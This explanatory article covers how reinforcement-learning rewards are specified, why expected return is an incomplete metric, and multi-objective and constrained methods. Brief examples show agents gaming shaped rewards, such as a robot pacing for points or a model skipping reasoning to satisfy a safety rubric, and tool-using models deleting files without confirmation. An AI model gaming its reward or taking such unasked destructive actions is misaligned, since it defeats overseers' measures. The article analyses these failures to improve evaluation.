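# Multi-objective and hard-to-specify goals in reinforcement learning, and why accumulated reward is an incomplete evaluation metric

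## What reward and return are, and how a return is formed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go, chess and StarCraft, to cool data centres, and to fine-tune language models.

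Training raises accumulated reward, so that is the obvious metric to report when training ends. This seems harmless in a game where the player's goal is to score points. But a machine that works among people must meet several goals at once, and some of them are hard to express as points. How well accumulated reward measures success therefore depends on what the reward includes.

### The Markov decision process

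The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. A hypothetical example is a robot that carries parcels from a depot to desks in an office building.

The robot's state at each moment includes its position on the floor plan, its battery charge, whether it is carrying a parcel, and where nearby people are standing. The robot chooses an action, such as a step in one of four directions or a pause. The action leads to a new state, partly by chance, because a wheel may slip or someone may walk out of a doorway. The probabilities of the possible next states are called transition probabilities. They must depend only on the current state and action, a requirement called the Markov property. If the risk of slipping depends on how recently a cleaner mopped the corridor, the state must include how long ago that was.

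The designers also choose a reward, say +100 for handing over the parcel, −1 for every time step and −20 for every bump into a person. One delivery run is an episode, which ends when the parcel arrives or after 300 steps. The robot's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

The return is the reward accumulated over one episode. If the robot takes a quiet detour of 40 steps and touches nobody, its return is 100 − 40 = 60. If it takes the busy direct corridor, arrives after 15 steps and bumps into one person on the way, its return is 100 − 15 − 20 = 65.

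Two runs of the same policy can turn out differently, so a policy has no single return. It has an expected return, the average over everything that might happen:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P,d_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, and $J(\pi)$ is its expected return.
- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at time step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode.
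- $r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward for taking that action in that state and landing in the next one.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible episodes. The randomness comes from the policy $\pi$, from the transition probabilities $P$ and from $d_0$, the distribution of starting states.

With $\gamma = 1$, every reward counts in full, as in the sums above. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery bonus of 100 received 40 steps ahead counts for about 67. Discounting can also keep the return finite in tasks that never end, where a plain sum could grow without limit. For example, a reward of +1 per step forever adds up to 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

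Nobody can observe $J(\pi)$ directly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that running the policy many times and taking the mean return gives an unbiased estimate of the expected return. Many learning algorithms roughly alternate between estimating $J$ for the current policy and moving to a policy with a higher estimate. Any definition of $J$ ranks all possible policies from worst to best, and training moves up that ranking, so even a perfect optimiser will arrive at the wrong policy if the ranking is wrong.

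### Three jobs for one function

Designers use the single reward function in the formula for several purposes. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) describes two, which are guiding the agent during training and defining correct behaviour. When researchers report expected return as a result, they also use the function to score the finished policy.

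To guide learning, a reward has to arrive often enough for the agent to tell better actions from worse ones. A robot that receives +1 on delivery and nothing otherwise has a clear goal, but at the start of training it wanders at random, almost never reaches a desk and so has almost nothing to learn from. When an agent is limited in its ability to reach its goals, the designer can also do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own, a finding that *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) takes as its starting point.

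*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) treats reward as one of two common mechanisms by which a person can specify an objective. (Researchers separately dispute the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether every goal can be expressed as a reward.) A reward states a goal correctly if it ranks outcomes correctly, whether or not an agent could learn from it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) judges a candidate reward by how closely its ranking of trajectories, the records of what happened in an episode, agrees with the ranking under a reference reward. It does not assess whether the candidate can train a policy.

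Researchers habitually use expected return as the score that describes a policy. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, has a training objective with two parts. One is the expected return, which the formula labels "performance". The other concerns evaluation, which in this paper means how accurately that return can be estimated.

Some returns are easy to interpret. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give two examples. If the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal, the expected return is the negative of the average travel time. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected return is the probability of winning. Most returns lack such a meaning. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the return by ten but leaves the best policies unchanged, so a return of 65 means little without the reward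 function.

Adding a constant, however, can change which policy is best. If the designers of the delivery robot add 2 points to the reward for every step, the penalty of −1 becomes a bonus of +1, and the best policy is now to wait until step 300 to hand over the parcel.

The jobs conflict most in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that hint at how to do the task. Suppose the parcel robot learns too slowly, and its designers add 3 points for every step that brings it nearer to the desk. The robot now gets frequent feedback, which helps early in learning. But a robot that takes the 15-step corridor without a bump collects 45 points for progress and 100 for the delivery, less 15 for time, for a total of 130. A robot that paces one step back and one step forward for all 300 steps collects 450 points for progress, less 300 for time, so it scores 150 without delivering the parcel.

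In this example, deducting 3 points for every step away from the desk is an easy fix, because the pacing then earns nothing. A small literature covers shaping methods of this kind, which guarantee that the best policies are the same with and without the extra reward. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping without such a guarantee can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and a designer who watches the learning curve will see only the faster learning.

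A reward that correctly states the goal is sometimes hard to learn from. Suppose the designers decide that bumping into a person should carry a reward of −500. A robot that never leaves the depot loses 300 points in time penalties, while one that takes the direct route and bumps into one person ends with −415. Early in training, when the robot still drives clumsily, it may therefore learn to stay put. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem for self-driving cars and suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. While the penalty is low, the return overstates how well a careless driver performs.

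For tasks with a natural end, the undiscounted sum of rewards is generally the correct objective, and researchers discount future rewards mostly because it helps deep networks learn. An algorithm can therefore maximise a different quantity from the one its designers care about, even if nobody has made a mistake.

One remedy is to write a true reward function for the goal and a separate shaping reward function for the hints, with a return for each. Knox recommends this, partly so that one function does not have to combine two kinds of signal. He says that most reinforcement learning problems in practice have only one reward function, and that it is shaped.

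### The performance function

Even a true reward is something the designers wrote, and they may have left things out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments, each with two functions. The agent observes the reward function $R$ and learns from it. The performance function $R^*$ is hidden from the agent and measures how well the agent does what the designers want, including acting safely.

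If $R$ and $R^*$ differ, the environment poses a specification problem. This happens with the parcel robot if its reward covers delivery, time and bumps, but the designers also care whether it scrapes glass doors on the way. An agent can then maximize its reward and still do badly.

If $R$ and $R^*$ are identical, any failure has another cause, and the environment poses a robustness problem. Suppose the designers have listed everything they care about, with the right weights, but the robot has only driven on dry floors. On the first wet day, it slides into someone. The reward correctly penalizes the collision, but the policy never learned to prevent it. A real robot can have both a misspecified reward and a robustness problem. The first calls for a better objective, and the second calls for better training or a more cautious policy.

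Leike and colleagues evaluate agents on a function the agents never see. They grant that this can seem unfair, but argue that such situations are likely to arise in safety-critical work, and that an algorithm could in principle find the right behaviour even when its initial reward is wrong.

The performance function has its own limits. Outside a test environment, nobody has written it down. It exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designers want, and even they cannot consult it. It also combines success and safety in one number, so a robot that harms nobody by staying in the depot all day can score lower than one that delivers parcels recklessly. Leike and colleagues accept this so that they can treat $R^*$ as the "ground truth" reward. As a result, a reader who sees only the total computed from $R^*$ cannot tell how much of it came from safety.

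### Four steps to a reported return

The number that ends up in a table of results is usually an average over some number $N$ of test episodes. Written out in full, without discounting, it is

$$\hat{J}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t}\;\sum_{j} w_j\,r_j\!\left(s_t^{i},a_t^{i},s_{t+1}^{i}\right)$$

where $i$ counts the episodes, $j$ counts the objectives and $w_j$ is the weight of objective $j$. Four steps lead to it, and information can go missing at each.

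1. The designers add several objectives together with weights. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the overall reward in this form, as a weighted sum of sub-rewards. For the parcel robot these are delivery, time and bumps. The return of 65 with a bump beats the return of 60 without one, and neither figure reveals whether anybody got hit.
2. A stand-in replaces the intended goal. The terms $r_j$ cover what the designers thought of and could measure. Scraped doors cost nothing if no term counts them.
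3. The designers take the score under training conditions. The states in the formula come from the building, the floors and the starting points on which the robot learned. On a wet floor the same policy would produce other states and another sum.
4. They average over episodes. A mean return of 60 over a hundred runs can come from a hundred runs at 60. It can also come from 95 smooth deliveries at 68 and 5 runs at −92, in each of which the robot hits three people and takes 132 steps to deliver the parcel.

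Fixing one step does not fix the others. Even a reward that matched the designers' wishes perfectly would still be combined in a weighted sum, tested on dry floors and averaged. Similarly, testing in a hundred different buildings would not fix the problem with the doors.

A high expected return shows that a policy does well on average, under the conditions tested, on the weighted objectives its designers wrote into the reward. To determine whether the policy is also safe, robust and acceptable on each objective, evaluators need to define other measures and report them separately from the reward.

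## Why safety is hard to write as a reward

Safety lacks four advantages that make some goals easy to reward. If the parcel robot only has to reach a certain desk, its designers can compare its coordinates with the desk's and give it 100 points when they match. They can state this goal in one line, the robot can check it with its own sensors, every successful run produces a signal, and no other goal competes with it.

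### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied accidents in complex systems for decades, defines safety in *Safety-III* (2026) as freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. She gives the example of a reliable gun, which someone can safely fire away from themselves in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall, so inspecting the gun can't settle whether firing it is safe. The blog post *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her summary that safety is "a system property, not a component property". The trade magazine *Control* reports her remark that accidents increasingly happen even though no part has failed.

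Safety is therefore a system-level goal, which means it depends on the machine, the people around it and the setting together. Engineers who follow Leveson begin with hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses her definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For the parcel robot, taking a blind corner at full speed is a hazard even when nobody is coming.

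Dobbe discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. American investigators found that the car's control system could not identify the truck and that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. A better objective for the driving software would have addressed at most the first problem.

In principle, a Markov decision process could include all of this, since its state can contain the driver's attention and the habits of everyone in the building. The obstacle is practical rather than mathematical. How well Leveson's methods carry over to AI is also an open question, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used them where everybody agrees on what is unsafe, such as a possible aeroplane crash.

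Reinforcement learning researchers do not agree on what "safe" means. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) found that researchers use it to mean performing consistently, respecting constraints, having the right objective, or letting people intervene. An emergency stop, for example, lets people intervene, but it is part of the system around the agent and no reward term can supply it.

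### Nobody can list all the harms in advance

Suppose a vase stands on a narrow table in the corridor, and the quickest route clips the table. The reward covers delivery, time and bumps into people, but not damage to the vase. Steering around the table takes two extra steps, which lowers the reward, so the optimal policy breaks the vase. Researchers call this a side effect, meaning a change to the surroundings that the task did not require and the reward does not count.

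The designers can add a penalty for the vase, but then they need one for the lamp, the wet paint and the laptop cable. Knox and colleagues repeat a warning from Amodei and colleagues that leaving something out of the reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a self-driving car is rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort, so it learns to accelerate and jerk in ways that make passengers uncomfortable. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem in deployed systems, where engineers train an agent on one metric and then discover others that they also need to maintain. Operators often assume the safety constraints and never write them down.

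For cases where nobody can write a full list, Amodei and colleagues proposed a general remedy of penalising the agent's impact on its environment. This would protect the vase without naming it. But the robot's job requires changes such as moving parcels and opening doors, so somebody must still specify which changes are welcome. Knox and colleagues add that such penalties share potential problems with reward shaping.

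*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) offers a better reply. It argues that although engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, they can prevent whole classes of accident by analysing hazards. For example, a speed limit near furniture protects the vase and a lamp that nobody thought of. This reduces the first difficulty, because a list of hazards can be much shorter than a list of harms. However, a speed limit restricts the robot's actions without assigning a penalty to damage, so this approach works best when designers handle safety outside the reward.

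### A reward cannot count what nobody observes

A program computes the reward from recorded information, and some harm does not appear in that information. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* mentions several things that can go unrecorded, including wear on a robot's motors and joints, build-up inside pipes, and the mental state of people who use a recommender system.

Dobbe treats observability as one of the conditions for keeping any process safe, meaning that its controller, human or machine, must be able to determine its state. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. Many families fell into heavy debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the model of the process should have included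 how a wrong classification affects a family's finances and health. Although the software was not a reinforcement learning agent, a reward computed from the same files would also have omitted these effects.

The problem also arises on a much smaller scale. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like, so the passenger briefly fears that the driver has not seen the car ahead. The driver then stops in good time, and the vehicle's log shows a safe stop. Designers could survey passengers after each ride, but self-reports are biased and constant surveys are a nuisance. They could instead check whether people use the service again, but people also come back because it is cheap.

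More sensors help; a microphone, for example, could detect breaking glass. But designers still have to list the harms in advance to know which sensors to install.

### Safety gives little signal until something goes wrong

Reaching a desk is an event. Safety mostly consists of events that do not happen.

Suppose one parcel robot slows down at a blind corner, which adds two steps to its run, and another does not. The second hits someone once in every 1,000 passes on average, so it has a 61% chance of hitting nobody over 500 runs ($0.999^{500}\approx0.61$). If it hits nobody, it scores two points more than the careful robot on every run, and the rewards show no sign of a problem.

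People draw the same false conclusion. Leveson writes that when no losses occur, they often believe risk has fallen, although only their perception has changed, and that the resulting overconfidence can raise the risk. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* notes that safety violations are likely to be very rare in a real system's logs, which are often the only data an algorithm has to learn from.

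Rewarding the robot for every step without an incident lets it collect more reward by taking longer, as with the constant added to the delivery reward. Penalties for near misses are more promising. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes several publications whose reward functions penalise near collisions as well as collisions. It also criticises the usual formulations for punishing crashes without rewarding low-risk driving.

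A near-miss penalty produces a signal much sooner, but it needs a definition of "near". If "near" is defined by distance, the reward starts to specify how to drive. Knox and colleagues classify rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, and note that such rules of thumb often discourage good driving in some situation. For example, a car rewarded for its distance from a truck on the left may drive too close to a cyclist on the right.

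### A sum needs a price for harm

Even when designers have listed a harm, can observe it and see it often, they must give it a number to include it in the reward. The parcel robot's reward is −20 for a bump and −1 for each time step, so hitting a person increases its total reward if that saves more than 20 steps. The building's owner has probably never considered that trade. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* says that owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise.

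Driving shows how difficult the conversions can be. Knox and colleagues try to define "obeying the law" as a quantity and find that the penalties include fines, hours lost in court and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious rate for converting between them. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would also set different rates, and the right balance may differ by region. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, two safety standards for road vehicles, defines safety in a way that a reward designer could use.

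Governments routinely put a price on harm. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to judge spending on small reductions in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money, partly because they found such figures more easily than they had expected. This would at least let people see and debate how the reward trades safety against other goals.

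A finite penalty for collisions is not enough if the stakeholders want a limit on harm, because enough deliveries can always make up for a collision. With a penalty of 500 points per collision, six quick deliveries worth 85 points each are enough. Leveson's definition, by contrast, refers to unacceptable losses. Designers can instead set a constraint, which is a separate limit on harm, but then the reward no longer expresses the safety goal.

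### The collision rates in published driving rewards

Designers assign penalties to harm, and Knox and colleagues worked out what some of these penalties imply. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and chose 10 for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length, so the team wrote to the papers' authors for the missing details.

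They developed eight checks. Four reveal faults in a reward function:

- It includes shaping that may change which policies are best.
- It ranks two outcomes in an order that people would agree is wrong.
- It tolerates more risk than people do.
- It has loopholes that trained agents exploit.

The other four are warning signs, namely missing attributes, attributes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

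To check the ranking, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. This mistake is easy to make. For example, if a full trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash deducts 30 points, crashing halfway earns 50 − 30 = 20 points, while parking earns none.

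To check the tolerance for risk, they added a trip that succeeds and looked for the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here $G$ is the return of one trip. Suppose parking scores 0, a success 100 and a crash −900. Then driving and parking score the same on average when the probability of success $p$ is 0.9, or nine successes for each crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car drives 95 km per collision at that point. Under this reward, any policy that crashes less often than once every 95 km scores better than staying parked.

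Knox and colleagues compared the collision rates that the nine reward functions would accept with collisions reported to the police in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it would have to be more than 2,000 times too low to change this result. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by road standards.

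The researchers did not necessarily find such crash rates acceptable, and many had probably never calculated them. Researchers may also set a low penalty deliberately to aid early learning. Of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards, most wisely compared policies by metrics other than return. But a good return under one of these reward functions would be almost no evidence of safety.

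### What happens when practitioners write a reward

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight said they had adjusted it until the agent behaved well. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

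They then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither, and chose the learning algorithm and its settings. Participants whose agents ranked in the top ten earned a \$10 bonus.

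Of the 30 final reward functions, 16 (53%) failed to express the task, meaning that the best policy under them did worse than the best policy under the true goal. When food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, 25 functions were valid, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 participants therefore wrote a reward that would have passed a test on the easy layout and failed on the hard one.

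In interviews and notes, Booth and colleagues found a common cause. Some 83% of participants scored each state by how good it seemed, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These scores rank the states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes for food risks getting thirsty far from the water and receiving negative rewards all the way back.

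Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least on the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, one reward function led to a cumulative true score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Researchers who use such a reward to compare algorithms will mostly learn which algorithm the reward was built for.

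An hour is short, the participants were mostly students, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task. Engineers with months to work would surely catch some of these mistakes. But the task was far easier than safety, because it had a single known goal that the program could measure at every step and no bystanders to harm.

### Rewards learned from human judgement

If people are bad at writing reward functions, perhaps an algorithm should learn them from people's preferences instead. In one common method, people watch pairs of short recordings of an agent's behavior and say which they prefer, and an algorithm fits a reward function that scores the preferred recordings higher.

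Raters' preferences can largely determine the penalty for a bump, without the raters having to name a number. Suppose a rater prefers the parcel robot's 40-step detour, worth 60 points, to the 15-step route with one bump. The shorter route earns 100 − 15 = 85 points before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 25 for the detour to score higher. Raters can also object to a broken vase when they see one, even if nobody had thought of vases before.

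People comparing pairs of recordings cannot object to what the recordings do not show, which may include hidden wear or a passenger's fear. Rare accidents may not appear in any of the pairs. Knox and colleagues add that many methods learn only the weights, so designers still have to choose the attributes, although deep neural networks may avoid this. They also see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and they consider blind trust in it unacceptable in driving. Their checks can provide a partial test of a learned reward.

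*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. This can expose a reward that contradicts its owner. But the paper itself warns that the metric may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person really believes. Learning thus replaces the problem of choosing weights with the problems of choosing what to show, whom to ask and how to check the result. (Strong optimisation against a learned reward brings further trouble, which belongs with reward hacking.)

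### Rubrics for language-model agents

A rubric is a checklist that turns a vague aim into questions with yes-or-no answers. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used rubrics to train language models that act through software tools. For each training task, GPT-5.1 writes criteria under four headings: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to the tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. Programs check almost all the criteria, and a judge model decides only whether the agent refused. The reward is

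$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}+R_r & \text{if the run is complete}\\[2mm] -0.5 & \text{if it hits the length limit}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the score under heading $i$, from −1 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. The term $R_r$ is −0.6 if the model leaves its final reasoning empty, and 0 otherwise.

Neither addition measures safety. Loye and colleagues added $R_r$ because a model could skip its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. They gave cut-off runs a fixed penalty because a rubric cannot reliably score an unfinished run. Under this penalty, a complete run with a rubric score of −0.8 receives a lower reward than a run that never finishes, so a badly behaving model could in theory gain by rambling until it hits the limit. This does not show that any model learned to do so.

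The method improved behaviour. When asked to "clear unnecessary files", most of the comparison models deleted files, while the rubric-trained model asked for confirmation first. The table gives average failure rates on four safety benchmarks and scores on a test of ordinary tool use. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Loye and colleagues selected these pairs using the same rubric reward.

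| Model | Training | Average risk, % (lower is safer) | Tool-use score, % |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | none added | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | none added | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | RUBAS | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | DPO | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | none added | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | DPO | 6.9 | 0.0 |

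The two lowest risk figures belong to broken models that repeat themselves or fail to call tools. These models do little harm because they can't complete tasks, like a robot that never leaves the depot. Loye and colleagues noticed this only because they measured usefulness separately, and they rightly excluded these models from the comparison.

Choosing the weights $w_i$ again requires deciding how much harm should count. When Loye and colleagues removed the heading for safe tool inputs, the safety score rose by 6.2 points and the tool-use score fell by 3.8. Somebody has to decide whether that is a good trade-off. Loye and colleagues set the weights for each type of task from such experiments, which makes the choice reproducible but does not show that users would agree with it.

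Whoever writes the rubric must then list the harms. When people revised the model-written rubrics for 200 training tasks, they generally made them stricter, mostly because the originals had been too permissive or too vague. Loye and colleagues expect failures on new kinds of attack that their list of risks does not cover. For practical use, they recommend monitoring the agent while it runs and having a person confirm high-impact actions.

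## Combining several objectives into one number

Suppose the parcel robot's designers change its reward to 100 points for a delivery, minus 1 for each minute and 50 for each collision with a person. Policy A takes 20 minutes per delivery and never collides, so its return is 100 − 20 = 80. Policy B takes 10 minutes and collides on one trip in five. Its return is 90 on a trip without a collision and 40 on a trip with one, so its expected return is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80.

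The two policies have the same expected return. Over 1,000 deliveries, A hits nobody, while B saves about 167 hours but hits someone 200 times. B would score higher if the collision penalty were 49 points, and A would score higher if it were 51.

### Vector rewards and Pareto-optimality

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward vector at each step, which is a list with one number per objective. Adding up these vectors over an episode gives the return vector. Suppose the entries are deliveries, minutes and collisions, with the last two negative because less is better. Then A's expected return vector is (1, −20, 0) and B's is (1, −10, −0.2).

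One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Both A and B dominate a policy C that takes 20 minutes and collides on one trip in five, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The designers can therefore reject C without discussing how bad a collision is, but they can't choose between A and B that way. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the return vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front.

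Linear scalarisation, the formal name for a weighted sum of objectives, settles the choice:

$$f_w(\pi)=\sum_{j} w_j\,J_j(\pi)$$

Here $J_j(\pi)$ is the expected return on objective $j$, and $w_j$ is its weight. With weights of 100, 1 and 50, A and B both score 80. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the sum, and if all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest sum is always Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But some Pareto-optimal policies never have the highest sum, whatever the weights.

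### Policies that no weights select

Say the robot delivers lunches to two floors. One policy brings 10 lunches to the first floor and none to the second, for a return vector of (10, 0). Another does the opposite and gets (0, 10). A third serves both floors but loses time in the lift, so it gets (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal.

If the first floor has a weight of $w$ and the second has a weight of $1-w$, the three policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the third policy never scores highest. If it delivered (6, 6) instead, it would score highest for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below that line.

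A designer who notices that the second floor gets no lunch might gradually increase that floor's weight. The second floor will still get no lunch until its weight passes one half, at which point the first floor will get none instead.

The same thing happens in a taxi example from *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025). A taxi has three time intervals left before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in neighbourhood A, serve one ride in A and one in B with a drive in between, or drive to B and serve two rides there. The return vectors are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 1 and the better of the two one-sided policies scores at least 1.2, so the balanced policy is never optimal.

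Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how many policies a learning algorithm misses in this way. In their first test, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. The objectives are treasure value and travel time, and the 10 Pareto-optimal solutions form a front that bends inwards. They trained an agent with each of 11 weightings, from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other. Together, the agents found only two of the solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest.

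Another method, Chebyshev scalarisation, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For the lunches, the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, the balanced policy scores better because it falls short by 6 on both floors, while each one-sided policy falls short by 10 on one floor. In the submarine test, Chebyshev scalarisation found three solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies in one run without weights, found nine.

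The second test had three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, finding 12 solutions against 9 in the paper's table (the text gives 14 and 11). Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of states. Both test environments are small, so these counts are weak evidence about large neural networks. They do show that trying many weights is a poor way to find the possible compromises, since 64 weightings produced about a dozen different solutions.

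### Averaging before or after combining

Weighted sums can be defended against the lunch example because the robot can alternate, serving the first floor one day and the second floor the next. Each floor then gets 5 lunches a day on average, which beats the balanced policy's (4, 4) on both objectives. If policies may alternate or toss a coin, the balanced policy is no longer Pareto-optimal in expected return, so it is correct not to select it.

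But under this plan, one floor goes without lunch every day. Whether that matters depends on whether people care about the long-run average or about each episode, which here is a day. Researchers have a criterion for each case. Let $R$ be the return vector of one episode and $u$ a utility function, which turns a vector into a single score:

$$\text{SER}=u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big]$$

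The scalarised expected return (SER) averages the vectors and then applies the utility. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility to each episode and then averages the scores. If the utility is the minimum, for example, a day's score is the number of lunches on the worse-served floor.

| Policy | Lunches per day | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alternate between floors | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | min(5, 5) = 5 | 0 |
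| Serve both floors | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Alternating scores higher under the SER, while serving both floors scores higher under the ESR. The two criteria always agree when the utility is a weighted sum, so people who use weighted sums never have to choose between them. For a utility that rewards balance, like the minimum, the SER is never lower than the ESR. An evaluator who averages each objective over many episodes and then checks the balance can therefore be far too optimistic about a typical episode.

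The comparison also depends on the length of an episode. If an episode lasts two days, alternating delivers (10, 10) per episode and serving both floors delivers (8, 8), so alternating is better on both criteria. A day is clearly the right period for lunches, but a month might be right for office supplies.

Peng and colleagues developed an algorithm for optimising the ESR, which is difficult because the best action depends on what has already happened in the episode. In their example, the utility is the product of two objectives, and the agent can choose a future worth (1, 1) or one worth (10, 0). Considering only future rewards, (1, 1) is better, because its product is 1 rather than 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better. Their algorithm therefore keeps a running total for each objective,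 rounded to a grid, and chooses actions based on the state, the totals and the time left. They prove that the result is close to optimal, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

They tested it on a simulated taxi that serves two to five queues of passengers. The table gives the average score of the worst-served queue. The two "turns" columns are for simple methods that serve each queue for a fixed time, one with learned policies and the other with policies computed from a model of the environment.

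| Queues | Peng and colleagues | Turns, learned | Turns, computed | Weighted sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.48 | 4.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues tried the weighted sum only with equal weights, and it always left at least one queue with nothing. Their own algorithm was clearly best with four or five queues, but taking turns did better when there were two. Their experiments used a coarser grid than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover these scores.

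A nonlinear utility still produces one number. If the minimum is 4, one floor received 4 lunches, but the other may have received 4 or 9. The utility is enough to choose a policy, but you still need the vector to see how each floor fared.

### Limits instead of weights

Designers who don't want to put a price on collisions can limit them instead. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to the usual reward and looks for

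$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_{c_k}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $k$ over an episode, and $d_k$ is the limit on that cost.

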